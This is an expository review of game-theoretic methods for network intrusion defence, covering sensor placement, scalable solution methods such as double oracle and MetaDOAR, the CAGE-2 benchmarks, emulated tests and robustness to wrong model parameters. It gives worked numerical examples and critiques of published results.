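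Unguard, the web application, has 33 nodes, 57 edges and no node that every attack must pass through. The three assumptions led to different placements. The best placements reduced the attacker's chance of success from about 37.5% with one sensor to 9% with five, while the shortest-path rule left it at 27.5%. One valuable location was a database that two separate kinds of attack had to pass through. A placement designed for a fully informed attacker did worse than the belief-based one when the attacker had only a belief.

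The attacker's knowledge therefore matters most when there are several good routes. All these percentages come from calculations on the graphs, not from actual attacks. Kouam and Rass also point out that real sensors miss things and that the defender in their model never learns from an alert.

### Is it safe to assume that the attacker knows everything?

The honeypot game and the stopping games both assume an attacker who sees everything except the defender's current move. The argument for this is that a better-informed attacker can ignore the extra information and act like a less informed one. If a defence limits the expected loss to 10 points against the better-informed attacker, a less informed one cannot cause a higher expected loss. Hammar and Stadler's results also show the danger of underestimating the attacker, since their fixed rules performed worse once the attacker had learned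 to exploit them.

A strategy that limits the defender's loss can still lose a lot to the attackers it actually faces. Galinkin and colleagues studied this difference in a stochastic Bayesian game, in which players are uncertain about hidden facts such as the opponent's type or knowledge. A ransomware attacker tries to take over more than 80% of the machines in a random 50-machine network. At each step, the defender can scan for intruders, make machines harder to attack, restore them to a clean state or do nothing. The defender sees only alerts, some of them false, and wins by removing the attacker or preventing the takeover until the game ends.

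One defender trained against an attacker that could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours. Another trained against an attacker that could see everything the defender saw. Both attackers were learning at the same time. After about 3,000 training games, each defender played 500 games against each kind of attacker and against a scripted attacker that neither defender had faced before.

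The defender trained against the well-informed attacker earned less on average across these tests. Both defenders did well against the scripted attacker. Galinkin and colleagues show the rewards only in charts, but they give exact figures for how often each defender used each move.

| Move | Cost | Trained against well-informed attacker | Trained against poorly informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
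| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 1.4% |
| Scan | 0.5 | 3.2% | 3.2% |
| Make machines slightly harder to attack | 1.5 | 16.1% | 20.7% |
| Make machines very hard to attack | 4 | 38.8% | 41.3% |
| Restore machines | 6 | 41.9% | 33.4% |

The pessimistic defender restored machines more often and spent an average of 4.32 points per move, compared with 3.98 for the other defender, a difference of about 8%. Galinkin and colleagues attribute its worse results to overreaction, including to false alerts.

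This doesn't contradict the argument for caution, which concerns the best possible defence against a well-informed attacker, because the pessimistic defender had not found that defence. During training it learned to lose by less rather than to win, and training for up to 10,000 games made it worse. The study therefore shows that facing too strong an opponent can spoil this kind of learning, but not how much a correctly calculated cautious defence would lose.

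In the network with nodes B to E, all four sensor placements are equally good against a fully informed attacker, so a defender who correctly calculates only the worst case might still put the sensor on D. An attacker who knows nothing then succeeds 80% of the time, compared with 40% if the sensor is on B or C. The defender can avoid this without giving up any protection by first finding all the placements with the best worst case, then choosing the one among them that does best against a less informed attacker.

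## Can the games be solved for networks with thousands of machines?

Shapley's iteration has to solve a payoff table for every state, and a network of 1,000 machines, each either safe or compromised, has about 10³⁰¹ states. Researchers avoid listing every state by approximating the value with a sum of local terms, by splitting the game into small separate games, or by starting with a few strategies and adding more as needed.

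### Adding up local values

A threat usually spreads between neighbours, so a machine's next state depends on only a few others. A game with this property is called factored. If each of 1,000 machines depends on itself and three neighbours, the transition rule has to cover 2⁴ = 16 combinations of states per machine, or 16,000 in all, for a given pair of moves.

The value is harder to shorten, because the expected damage can still be different in every state. Huang, Chen and Zhu (2017), in *A Large-Scale Markov Game Approach to Dynamic Protection of Interdependent Infrastructure Networks*, therefore approximate it. The simplest approximation of this kind is

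v(s) ≈ w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ

where xᵢ is 1 if machine i is compromised and 0 if not. For 1,000 machines, the analyst then has to find only 1,001 weights.

The game in the 2017 paper is zero-sum and has a single controller, meaning that only one player's moves affect the next state. A linear program can solve such a game. Suppose the controller is the attacker. For every state s and attacker move a, the values must satisfy

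v(s) ≥ Σ_d q(d | s) r(s, a, d) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where q(d | s) is the probability that the defender chooses d. The program makes the values as small as these constraints allow. The unknown q multiplies only the damage r, which is known. If the defender's moves also affected P, q would multiply the unknown v(s′) as well, and the program would no longer be linear.

Replacing v with the sum makes the average over next states easy to calculate, because the average then depends only on each machine's own chance of being compromised. There is still a constraint for every state, but a solver can find the tightest one by dealing with one machine at a time. In a chain of 20 machines, it finds the worst condition of the first machine for each condition of the second, then does the same for the second and third, and continues down the chain. This takes 19 × 4 = 76 sums instead of over a million.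 The saving disappears in a dense network. If 30 machines all depend on each other, the first step alone needs a table with 2²⁹ (over 500 million) entries.

The defender would also have a long list of probabilities if they could differ in every state, so the game lets decisions depend only on local information. Huang, Chen and Zhu note that an exact solution is infeasible even with 15 nodes in a related model where no attacker makes choices. Fifteen two-state nodes have only 32,768 combined states, but if the defender can act on any combination of nodes, there are over a billion pairs of states and moves.

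A sum of local terms is inaccurate when machines back each other up. Suppose the expected damage is 10 points if two redundant servers are both compromised and zero otherwise. Because the constraints don't let the sum underestimate the damage, a sum that treats the two servers alike must assign at least 5 points to losing just one of them. A separate term for the pair would fix this, but 1,000 machines have 499,500 pairs, so the analyst has to know which pairs need a term.

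Allowing only one player to control the transitions is a more serious limitation for games about spreading threats. If only the attacker's moves affect the next state, a defence can reduce the present damage but can't stop the threat from spreading. If only the defender's moves affect it, the attacker can't choose where the threat spreads. Neither version can represent a defender trying to cut an edge before the attacker crosses it.

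### Splitting the game into one game per node

*Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, a doctoral thesis by Kim Hammar, splits the game instead of approximating its value. Hammar and Stadler had introduced the method in *Scalable Learning of Intrusion Responses through Recursive Decomposition* (2023).

The network in this game runs several workflows, each a tree of nodes that together provide a service. Clients and the attacker both reach the workflows through a gateway. For each node, the state records its network zone, whether the attacker has discovered it and whether the attacker has compromised it. The attacker can scan a node, guess passwords or try an exploit. The defender can move a node to another zone, redirect or block its traffic, shut it down or revoke access to it. Both players see the alerts, but the defender can't see what the attacker has discovered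 or compromised, and the attacker can't see the zones.

With six zones, each node has 6 × 2 × 2 = 24 possible conditions, so the 64-node test network has about 2 × 10⁸⁸ states. Hammar proves that the players can nevertheless work out their best responses one node at a time and lose nothing, provided that:

- a node's next state depends only on its own state and on the moves made against or for it
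- a node's alerts depend only on its own state
- the payoff is a sum with a separate term for each node
- both players can act on every node in the same step, so that effort spent on one node takes nothing away from another.

The condition on next states rules out lateral movement, since compromising one node can't make another easier to reach. Suppose a compromised workstation does 2 points of damage and a compromised database does 20. The attacker can reach the database only through the workstation, and gets one attempt on each with a 50% chance of success. If the workstation stays on, the expected loss is 0.5 × 2 + 0.25 × 20 = 6 points, so the defender should shut it down if doing so loses 3 points. In a separate game for the workstation, the expected damage would be only 1 point, so the defender would leave it on.

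The condition on payoffs is also restrictive. To satisfy it, the thesis assumes that each node belongs to one workflow and that its usefulness is proportional to the number of active nodes in the part of the tree that starts with it. A chain of three active nodes then scores 3 + 2 + 1 = 6. Shutting down the first node lowers the score only to 5, although clients can no longer reach the other two through it. The published test settings seem to count only the nodes that the gateway can still reach, which would make the nodes' payoffs depend on each other again. Several workflows in the test network also share switches. Hammar suggests splitting a shared node into virtual nodes, but an intruder who controls the real machine might then control all the virtual ones at once.

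When the conditions hold, the size of each small game doesn't depend on the size of the network. From the defender's point of view, the attacker's progress on a node has only three stages: unknown, discovered and compromised. A boundary called a switching curve then divides the defender's possible beliefs into those where its best response is to wait and those where its best response is to act. As in the stopping game, this holds only if more alerts are stronger evidence of an attack.

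The players again learn through fictitious self-play, computing best responses to each other in rounds. With 64 nodes, each round involves 128 one-player problems, which separate processors can solve in parallel. The largest game a computer can handle therefore grows in proportion to its number of processors. By that rule, 1,000 nodes would need about 16 times as many processors as 64 nodes for the same running time.

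In simulation, the learned best responses came close to the performance of a player who knew the opponent's moves in advance. When the game wasn't split, or was split only into workflows, learning didn't reach that level within the measured time. Although the split is exact, the solution is approximate because even a single node's game was too hard for the standard exact method. Hammar therefore used a neural network for the attacker's responses and searched for the defender's switching curves by trial and error.

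### Starting with a few strategies

The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum introduced in 2003, doesn't need the nodes to be independent. It starts with a few strategies for each player, solves the small game they form, and looks for each player's best response to that solution among all possible strategies. It adds these responses to the game and repeats until neither player has a better response.

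In the original two-server game, the defender loses six hours if the database server is lost and three if the web server is lost. We can add a mail server worth one hour and a print server worth half an hour, and let the defender guard one of the four. If the attacker's only strategy at first is to strike the web server, and the defender's is to guard the mail server, the loss is three hours. The attacker's best response is to strike the database server, and the defender's is to guard the web server.

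With these added, the attacker always strikes the database server, for a loss of six hours. The attacker has nothing better, but the defender's best response is now to guard the database server. The table becomes:

| Hours lost | Guard mail server | Guard web server | Guard database server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike web server | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Strike database server | 6 | 6 | 0 |

The defender again guards the database server two times in three and the web server otherwise, for an expected loss of two hours. Attacking the mail or print server would gain the attacker less, and guarding either of them would not reduce the loss, so the method stops. It needed only six of the table's 16 entries. With 100 more servers worth up to two hours each, the same six entries would still be enough, although the full table would have 10,816.

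Nobody can know in advance how many strategies the method will need, and in the worst case it adds all of them. In a game of many steps, each strategy is a complete plan for reacting to everything the player might observe, so finding the best response is itself a large problem.

Researchers therefore often train a neural network to find a good response, which weakens the guarantee. The exact method searches every strategy, so if it finds no better response, the current solution must be an equilibrium of the full game. Training may miss a better response even when one exists. If the attacker in the example never learned to strike the database server, the method would stop with the defender guarding the web server 75% of the time and the mail server 25%. The calculated loss would be 0.75 hours, but a real attacker could cause a loss of six hours.

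If every learned response comes within ε of the best one, neither player can gain more than ε by changing strategy at the end. But measuring ε requires the true best response, which the learned response was meant to replace. Hammar estimates how far the strategies are from equilibrium by training new responses against them. This can reveal a weakness, but if the new responses are poor, the strategies look safer than they are.

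### A simulator with learned responses

*CyGym* (Lanier and Vorobeychik, 2025) combines double oracle with a network simulator. Each simulated device has an operating system, applications and work to do, and the exploits come from NIST's public database of vulnerabilities. The attacker starts without a map of the network and must probe it. The defender sees device settings and anomaly scores, but not which devices are compromised. Probes and exploits produce network traffic, so an attacker who moves faster is easier to detect.

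The general model includes both path cuts and node removal. In the case study, based on the Volt Typhoon intrusions into US infrastructure, the defender can block and unblock connections, clean or upgrade devices, scan for anomalies, and save or restore the state of the network. Cleaning and upgrading keep a device busy, so they delay useful work. The defender can choose several devices at once, so even ten devices give 1,024 combinations.

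The learning method, DOAR, trains a second network, called a critic, to estimate how much a move is worth. For each device separately, the program lists the possible moves, keeps those with the highest estimates and picks one at random, favouring higher estimates. It then merges the picks into a joint move. The work grows with the number of devices instead of the number of combinations, but the program can miss moves that are useful only together. For example, blocking one of two parallel routes may achieve nothing unless the other is blocked too. The merged move also has only one type of action, which the program selects by its position in a list. If the program picks cleaning for one device and blocking for another, it applies one of those actions to both.

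The main tests used ten devices, 40% of them compromised at the start, plus five devices under the attacker's permanent control. The fixed schedule in the table is a scan every 7 days and a full reset every 30 days. All three defenders faced the trained attacker.

| Defence | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with DOAR | −14.7 | 1,328 |
| No defence | −38.4 | 1,274 |
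| Fixed schedule | −442.2 | 840 |

The trained defender did best on its own measure, but the attacker gained slightly more against it than against no defence. That is possible because the game isn't zero-sum. The fixed schedule restricted the attacker most but was by far the worst for the defender. Against that schedule, the trained attacker did worse than an attacker that chose its actions at random, which earned 1,044.

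Lanier and Vorobeychik take the results to confirm that the trained strategies are close to an equilibrium. Beating random, idle and scheduled opponents is weak evidence for that, because there may be a stronger opponent that the training didn't find. They also found that in larger networks, where a single scan covers a smaller share of the devices, defenders scanned less often and a larger share of devices was compromised.

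### Choosing a few devices out of thousands

With thousands of devices, even considering each one separately at every step takes too long. Lanier and Vorobeychik (2026), in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, add a filter to DOAR and call the result MetaDOAR. The filter gives each device a score based on its identity, its number of connections, whether it is visible, whether the attacker owns it, and the current observations. DOAR then considers only the k devices with the highest scores. In the main tests, k was the base-10 logarithm of the number of devices, rounded up:

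| Devices in the network | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices considered | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The filter learns by raising the scores of all the devices it selected after a good result and lowering them after a bad one. It can't identify which device was responsible for the result, and it gets no direct feedback on devices it left out.

To save computation, MetaDOAR also stores the critic's estimates and reuses them when a similar situation recurs. It discards an estimate when the device or one of its direct neighbours changes, or after a limited time. A change further away may make a stored estimate wrong before it is discarded.

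The tests compared MetaDOAR with DOAR and five other learning methods, all with the same amount of training. The table shows the average payoff per device.

| Devices | DOAR | Best of the other five | MetaDOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24.88 | 50.01 | 51.52 |
| 50 | 0.008 | 2.27 | 2.97 |
| 100 | 0.996 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 | 0.140 |
| 10,000 | 0.006 | 0.007 | 0.010 |

MetaDOAR had the highest average at every network size, but each result comes from only two training runs. With ten devices, the margin of error was about 23 points, which is too large to tell whether MetaDOAR was better than its best competitor.

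It is also unclear whether the attacker, the defender or both benefited from the higher payoffs, because the figures seem to average the two players' payoffs. That average would always be zero in a zero-sum game, which is how the paper defines its game, but the tests use the CyGym case study, which isn't zero-sum.

A separate test with 1,000 devices supports the idea that a few devices are enough. The payoff was 138.7 when the filter selected three devices, 138.9 with 15 and 135.1 with 150. The differences are too small to show that selecting fewer is better, but selecting only three apparently didn't hurt.

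Lanier and Vorobeychik tested payoffs on networks of up to 10,000 devices. At 20,000, they measured only computing time and memory. Several competing methods ran out of memory at that size, but MetaDOAR, DOAR and one other could still run. MetaDOAR used about 1.4 GB and took one to two milliseconds to build a table of payoffs, with little change as the network grew. It typically used about as much time and memory as DOAR, so the evidence that the filter improves on DOAR comes mainly from the payoffs.

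### How much the filter can lose

Lanier and Vorobeychik also prove a limit on the loss from ignoring most devices. Let e be the most that the filter can lose in any state by excluding the best move, counting that move's effect on the future. The player may lose that much at every step, so by the same discounted series that limits the total damage, the total loss is at most

e / (1 − γ)

If e is 0.5 points and γ is 0.8, the total loss is at most 2.5 points. The tests used a γ of 0.99, which raises the limit to 50 points. Guaranteeing a total loss of at most 5 points at that γ would require the filter to lose at most 0.05 points in any state. The paper doesn't measure e, which would require knowing the value of every excluded move in every state.

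The proof assumes that the opponent's mixed strategy is fixed, and that the player knows the exact long-term value of each move and always picks the best one the filter leaves. It therefore doesn't cover errors in the critic's estimates or in the stored values, either of which could add to the loss even if the filter never excluded a good move.

The proof also assumes that the player can work out the state from past observations. In the office example, one alert raised the probability of an intruder on the file server to only 25%, and further observations may never show whether one is there. A filter that always keeps the right device for a known state can still fail when the defender doesn't know the state. For example, if an intruder is equally likely to be on any of ten machines and the best move is to scan all ten, a filter that keeps only four machines rules out that move.

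## How well do the computed strategies work outside the model?

A strategy that is optimal in the game can fail on a real network if the game misrepresents the network or the attacker. How much a test reveals about this risk depends on where researchers run the strategy.

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Solved numerical example | What follows from the assumptions | Whether the assumptions fit any network |
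| Simulation | How a strategy does over many random attacks, and whether a learning method works | Anything the programmers left out |
| Emulated network running real software | Whether real alerts, delays and failures upset the strategy | Attackers and users who don't follow the test's scripts |
| Live system | How the strategy copes with real intruders, and what it costs real users | What would have happened without it, unless there is a comparison |

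The three-node game and the cloud game are numerical examples. Many other studies test their strategies only in simulation. *CSLE* (Hammar, 2026) compares 19 platforms for training security strategies, ten of which, including CyGym, offer only simulation.

### Scripted attackers on a simulated network

The CAGE challenges are competitions in automated cyber defence, held in a simulator with attackers that the organisers wrote for each scenario (*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, 2023). Researchers have published more than 35 methods for the second challenge, CAGE-2, according to Le and Stadler's *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model* (2025).

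The CAGE-2 network has 11 hosts in three zones. The attacker takes over a client machine, moves to an enterprise host and from there tries to disrupt a server in the operational zone. The defender sees only alerts. It can examine a host, set up a decoy service, remove malware or restore the host to a clean state, but it can't cut a path or take a node offline permanently. The defender loses 1 point each time it restores a host. At every step, it also loses 0.1 points for each compromised client, 1 point for each other compromised host, and a further 10 if the attacker is disrupting the target server.

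This game has about 10³⁹ states, far too many to compute the exact probability of each. Le and Stadler's method, BF-PPO, keeps a sample of possible states instead. After each step, it runs states from the sample forward in the simulator and keeps those that produce the alerts the defender saw. It then picks one of those states at random, and a neural network chooses a move for that state.

The two attackers are B-line, which has the network layout and goes straight to the target, and Meander, which explores and tries to take over each host it finds. The table compares the defender's average loss over 100 games with that of CARDIFF, the top method on the competition's leaderboard.

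| Attacker | Steps per game | CARDIFF | BF-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-line | 30 | 3.41 | 3.42 |
| B-line | 100 | 13.76 | 12.82 |
| Meander | 30 | 5.64 | 4.22 |
| Meander | 100 | 16.60 | 11.56 |

Against B-line, BF-PPO and CARDIFF score so closely that chance could explain the difference. Against Meander, BF-PPO is clearly better, but it had an advantage because Le and Stadler trained a separate strategy for each attacker, whereas the challenge requires a defender to work without knowing which attacker it faces (*Beyond CAGE*, 2022). In Le and Stadler's own training runs, where both methods trained against a known attacker, BF-PPO still did better, although CARDIFF was improving when training stopped.

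BF-PPO also relies on the attacker's script during play, because the simulator that updates its sample of states contains that script. If the defender faced a different attacker, its beliefs would be wrong from the first unexpected move.

Later work has kept the same two opponents, B-line and Meander. In *Ask the Expert*, Martinez, Satyam and colleagues (2026) let a language model advise the defender during training on which host to repair and how, then removed it. On CAGE-2, this defender lost an average of 17.9 points against B-line and 28.6 against Meander, compared with 21.5 and 30.4 for a defender trained the ordinary way.

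### Why a good score doesn't show an equilibrium

Suppose a benchmark for the original two-server game uses an attacker who always strikes the database server. A defender who always guards that server loses nothing, and so ranks above one who plays the equilibrium strategy and loses two hours per attack. But a new attacker could strike the web server every time, and the top-ranked defender would then lose three hours per attack.

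The winning entry to the first CAGE challenge may have a similar weakness. *Beyond CAGE* reports that the entry's developers trained one strategy against B-line, another against Meander, and a third that only chooses between them. This is a sensible way to win the competition, but the training does not prepare the defender for an intruder who begins like one script and continues like the other.

To test whether a pair of strategies is an equilibrium, the analyst fixes the defence and searches for the attack that does the most damage against it, then fixes the attack and searches for the best defence. In a zero-sum game, the pair's exploitability is the sum of what each player could gain by switching strategies while the other does not. It is zero at equilibrium, and three hours when the defender always guards the database server and the attacker always strikes it. Le and Stadler do not search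 for the best attack on a fixed CAGE-2 defender or solve CAGE-2 as a game, and leave both to future work.

### From simulation to real software

Hammar's platform, CSLE, builds a working copy of a network from containers, which are isolated packages of real software. Scripted clients use the copy's services, and scripted attackers run real scans and exploits. Hammar measures alerts on the copy, fits a model to them, trains strategies in simulation and then tests them on the copy. The training is done in simulation because an attack or a defensive change can take minutes on the copy but only milliseconds in simulation.

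The tests covered four tasks:

- blocking or redirecting traffic in a network of 31 hosts
- moving services between zones, or shutting them down, in a network of 64
- deciding when to rebuild compromised copies of a web service
- deciding how many copies of that service to run

Three of the six learning problems had a fixed attacker, and the other three were games in which the attacker adapted. The traffic game is Hammar and Stadler's stopping game, and the zone game is the one Hammar splits into a separate game for each node.

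The learned strategies did slightly worse on the emulated networks than in simulation. They did considerably better there than two fixed rules, one that blocked traffic once the probability of a compromise exceeded 75%, and one that rebuilt a component after any alert of medium or higher priority. These tests are better evidence than simulation alone because real programs generated the alerts. But as in the earlier stopping-game tests, the simulated alerts came from measurements on the same networks, so the simulated and emulated results were likely to be close. Hammar did not test the strategies in a production environment, for safety and operational reasons.

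### Protecting two water tanks

An industrial plant is a harder case because both an attack and a drastic defence can disrupt a physical process. In *Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems*, Le and Stadler (2026) emulated a plant in which two controllers run two water tanks. The attacker starts in the office network and must take over one of three supervisory machines before tampering with a tank. The defender sees only how many data packets pass between parts of the network. It loses 2 points for resetting a supervisory machine, 3 for resetting a tank's control process, 12 for resetting everything, and 10 for each step that a tank is corrupted.

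Fully describing how traffic depends on the state and the defender's move would have taken about 100 million measurements, or roughly 100 years at 30 seconds each. Le and Stadler instead assumed that traffic depends only on the attacker's current move, and collected 40,000 measurements in 14 days. Under this assumption, an intruder who holds a machine but does nothing looks the same as no intruder.

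The computed strategies were tested against three attackers: one that goes for a tank as fast as possible, one that explores first, and one that avoids recently reset components. Even the third follows a fixed rule and doesn't learn. Each strategy played 20 games of 100 steps against each attacker on the emulated plant, which took about 17 hours per pairing.

BF-PPO had the lowest losses of the methods that used only traffic data, and its losses were close to those of a defender who could see the true state. It did worse on the emulated plant than in simulation, as Le and Stadler expected. It also beat a rule that reset a component once its expected damage passed a threshold, but the published comparison covers only the simulation. The model treats every action as immediate and ignores safety limits on resets, which is a serious omission where a reset can interrupt production. Le and Stadler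 plan a further test on an industrial testbed.

### Using Cut-the-Rope to guide AI agents

Experts normally draw the attack graph for Cut-the-Rope, a game in which a defender inspects a network without knowing where the intruder is. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a language model to build the graph from the logs of AI agents that test networks for weaknesses. A program solves the game on this graph, and a language model turns the solution into a short briefing that is added to the agents' instructions. The cycle repeats as the agents work.

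In the defensive test, two teams competed, each with one attacking agent and one defending agent. Both teams used the same language model, but only one team's defending agent received briefings. That team won 57.1% of matches and lost 28.6% in the first exercise, and won 25% and lost 15% in the second. The remaining matches were ties.

The paper gives 25 matches per pairing, but 25 matches can't produce these percentages. They would fit 12 wins and 6 losses in 21 matches, and 5 wins and 3 losses in 20. If those are the true counts, the guided team won 17 of the 26 matches that had a winner. Two equally good teams would produce a result at least that favourable to the guided team about 8% of the time, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. Both exercises were rated "very easy". Other ways of distributing the briefings gave mixed results, and guiding only the attacking agent didn't help.

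It is also unclear how much the game itself helped. The unguided team received no briefing, so a plain summary of the logs might have helped as much as an equilibrium. The numbers on the graph are effort scores, not success probabilities. They are based on how many messages, how much text and how much money the AI agent needed to get from one step to the next weakness. (The formula gives the highest scores to the easiest steps, although the paper's text describes a high score as greater effort.) An attacker with different tools might easily complete a step that took the agent a long time.

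Seven of the nine authors work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software, and the agents ran on the company's language model. A comparison by an outside group, with a briefing that leaves out the equilibrium, would be more convincing.

### What happens when the numbers are wrong

Most games in this field depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Some are chosen for illustration, as in the three-node game, and others come from vulnerability scores, as in the cloud game. A vulnerability score describes a flaw in general, so it doesn't measure how likely a particular intruder is to exploit it on a particular network, or what the machine is worth to its owner.

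Suppose an intruder on a workstation has time for one attack, on either a database worth 20 points or a file server worth 10. The analyst estimates a success probability of 0.6 for the database and 0.3 for the file server. If the defender cuts the edge to the database, the network loses 4 points of service and the intruder attacks the file server instead. Removing the workstation loses 9 points but prevents either attack.

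| Expected loss | Do nothing | Cut the edge to the database | Remove the workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimates are correct | 12 | **7** | 9 |
| File server attack really succeeds with probability 0.6 | 12 | 10 | **9** |
| File server is really worth 20 | 12 | 10 | **9** |
| File server is really worth 60 | 18 | 22 | **9** |

The estimates favour a path cut, but doubling either number for the file server makes node removal better. In those two cases, a defender who cuts the edge loses only 1 point more than necessary. An error just large enough to change the best move usually does little harm, because the two moves are then almost equally good. In the last row, where the file server holds the company's only backups but the analyst has valued it as ordinary storage, the cut loses 13 points more than removal and is worse than doing nothing.

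Over many steps, small errors can add up. Hammar proves that the predicted value of any pair of strategies is wrong by at most

αγβ / (1 − γ)²

Here α is the largest total error in the probabilities of the next states, β is the largest payoff in one step, and γ is the discount factor. If the model gives two outcomes probabilities of 0.505 and 0.495 when both are really 0.5, α is 0.01. With β at 1 point and γ at 0.8, the prediction is off by at most 0.2 points. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 99 points, which is almost no guarantee because the total itself can't exceed 100.

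The bound describes the worst case, and a test on the emulated network was more encouraging. Intrusions there began with probability 0.01 per step, but Hammar trained defenders in simulations that used other values. These simulations were noticeably wrong about how well the defenders would perform, yet the defenders did almost as well on the emulated network as before. One likely reason is that alerts soon outweigh a poor starting estimate. In the earlier office example, an alert was three times as likely with an intruder on the file server as without one, so a single alert tripled the odds of an intrusion there, which mattered more than doubling the initial odds.

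That test changed one number in a model where the defender only decides when to act, so it doesn't show that a choice between cutting a path and removing a node would be equally robust. An analyst can check how robust that choice is by solving the game again with other plausible values. In the example, cutting the path remains the best move as long as the attack on the file server succeeds less than half the time.

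### Attackers who don't play optimally

An equilibrium assumes that both players work out their best strategies, which few intruders do. In a zero-sum game, the defender's equilibrium strategy still limits the expected loss to the value of the game against any attacker, but the defender gives up the chance to exploit the attacker's mistakes. An equilibrium strategy doesn't guarantee such a limit when the players have separate payoffs.

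*Network Defense Decision-Making Method Based on Stochastic Game and Improved WoLF-PHC* and *Optimal Decision-Making Approach for Cyber Security Defense Using Game Theory* (2019) both argue that assuming full rationality makes attacker-defender games less accurate and less useful as guidance. Both instead let the defender learn from the attacker it actually faces.

WoLF stands for "win or learn fast", and PHC for "policy hill-climbing". The method estimates how good each move is in each state. After every step, it shifts some probability towards the move with the highest estimate. The shift is small if the current strategy is doing better than the defender's average strategy so far, and larger if it is doing worse.

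Suppose attackers in the two-server game strike both servers equally often. A defender then loses an average of 1.5 hours per attack when guarding the database server and three when guarding the web server. A defender who currently guards the database server 50% of the time expects to lose 2.25 hours. If the defender has guarded it 60% of the time on average so far, that average strategy would lose only 2.1 hours. Because the current strategy does worse, the defender takes a large step, perhaps from 50% to 58%. Once the share has risen well above the average, the steps become small. Small steps while winning give the opponent time to react and make it less likely that the two players keep cycling through the same strategies.

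The improved version takes its states and moves from an attack graph to keep the game small. It also adds eligibility traces, which credit each result to recent moves, not just the latest one, so the defender learns faster. The paper reports that the learned strategy did better than the Nash equilibrium strategy when the attacker was not fully rational.

This result is expected, because the best reply to a particular attacker can never do worse against that attacker than an equilibrium strategy. In the two-server game, the best reply would save half an hour per attack, but it is hard to learn in time. Estimating the attackers' habits to within about five percentage points takes around 100 attacks, which is ten years of data for a company that suffers ten such attacks a year. By then the attackers may have changed. Learning during operation therefore suits frequent, repetitive attacks such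 as automated scans better than rare intrusions by skilled groups.

Defenders make systematic mistakes too. In an experiment by Cason, an economist at Purdue University, people distributed defences over an attack graph to protect a critical node. The results supported the hypothesis that people weigh probabilities non-linearly, for example by treating a rise from 0% to 5% as more important than one from 50% to 55%. A computed strategy could correct such errors, but only if staff trust it enough to follow it when it looks wrong to them.

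### Routes that aren't on the map

An attack graph contains only the weaknesses that somebody has found. A graph built from an AI agent's logs is even narrower, because it shows only what the agent tried. The language models that Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested found 70–90% of the nodes in experts' graphs of the same exercises, and the experts may have missed some too.

One remedy is to add hypothetical exploits for undisclosed vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the software's maker doesn't know about or hasn't yet fixed. Suppose the known flaw in a database server has a patch, and an intruder on a workstation has a 5% chance of holding an undisclosed exploit for any given program. The next table compares four defences.

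| Defence | Chance of reaching the database, known flaws only | With undisclosed flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Patch the database server | 0% | 5% |
| Patch it and put a server with different software in front | 0% | 0.25% |
| Patch it and put a server with the same software in front | 0% | 5% |
| Cut the edge | 0% | 0% |

An ordinary attack graph treats all four as equally good. The extended graph shows that a patch stops only the exploit it was made for, while a path cut stops every exploit that needs the connection, and that adding a server helps little if the same flaw opens both machines. If the database is worth 100 points, cutting the edge after patching prevents another 5 points of expected damage, so the cut is worthwhile if it reduces service by less than 5 points.

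The 5% is a guess, because there are no records of flaws that nobody has found. If the true figure is 1%, the cut is worth only 1 point. An analyst can avoid the guess by counting the different undisclosed exploits an intruder would need. The first and third defences each require one, and the second requires two. The analyst can use this count to rank the defences, but not to decide how much service to give up for them.

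Hypothetical exploits also can't reveal a connection missing from the map, such as a forgotten remote-access link or a backup drive that staff carry between machines. If the intruder has such a route, the last row of the table and every minimum cut the analyst calculates are wrong. Researchers could measure the effect on an emulated network by deleting some real routes from the defender's model, letting the attacker use them, and recording how much the damage rises.
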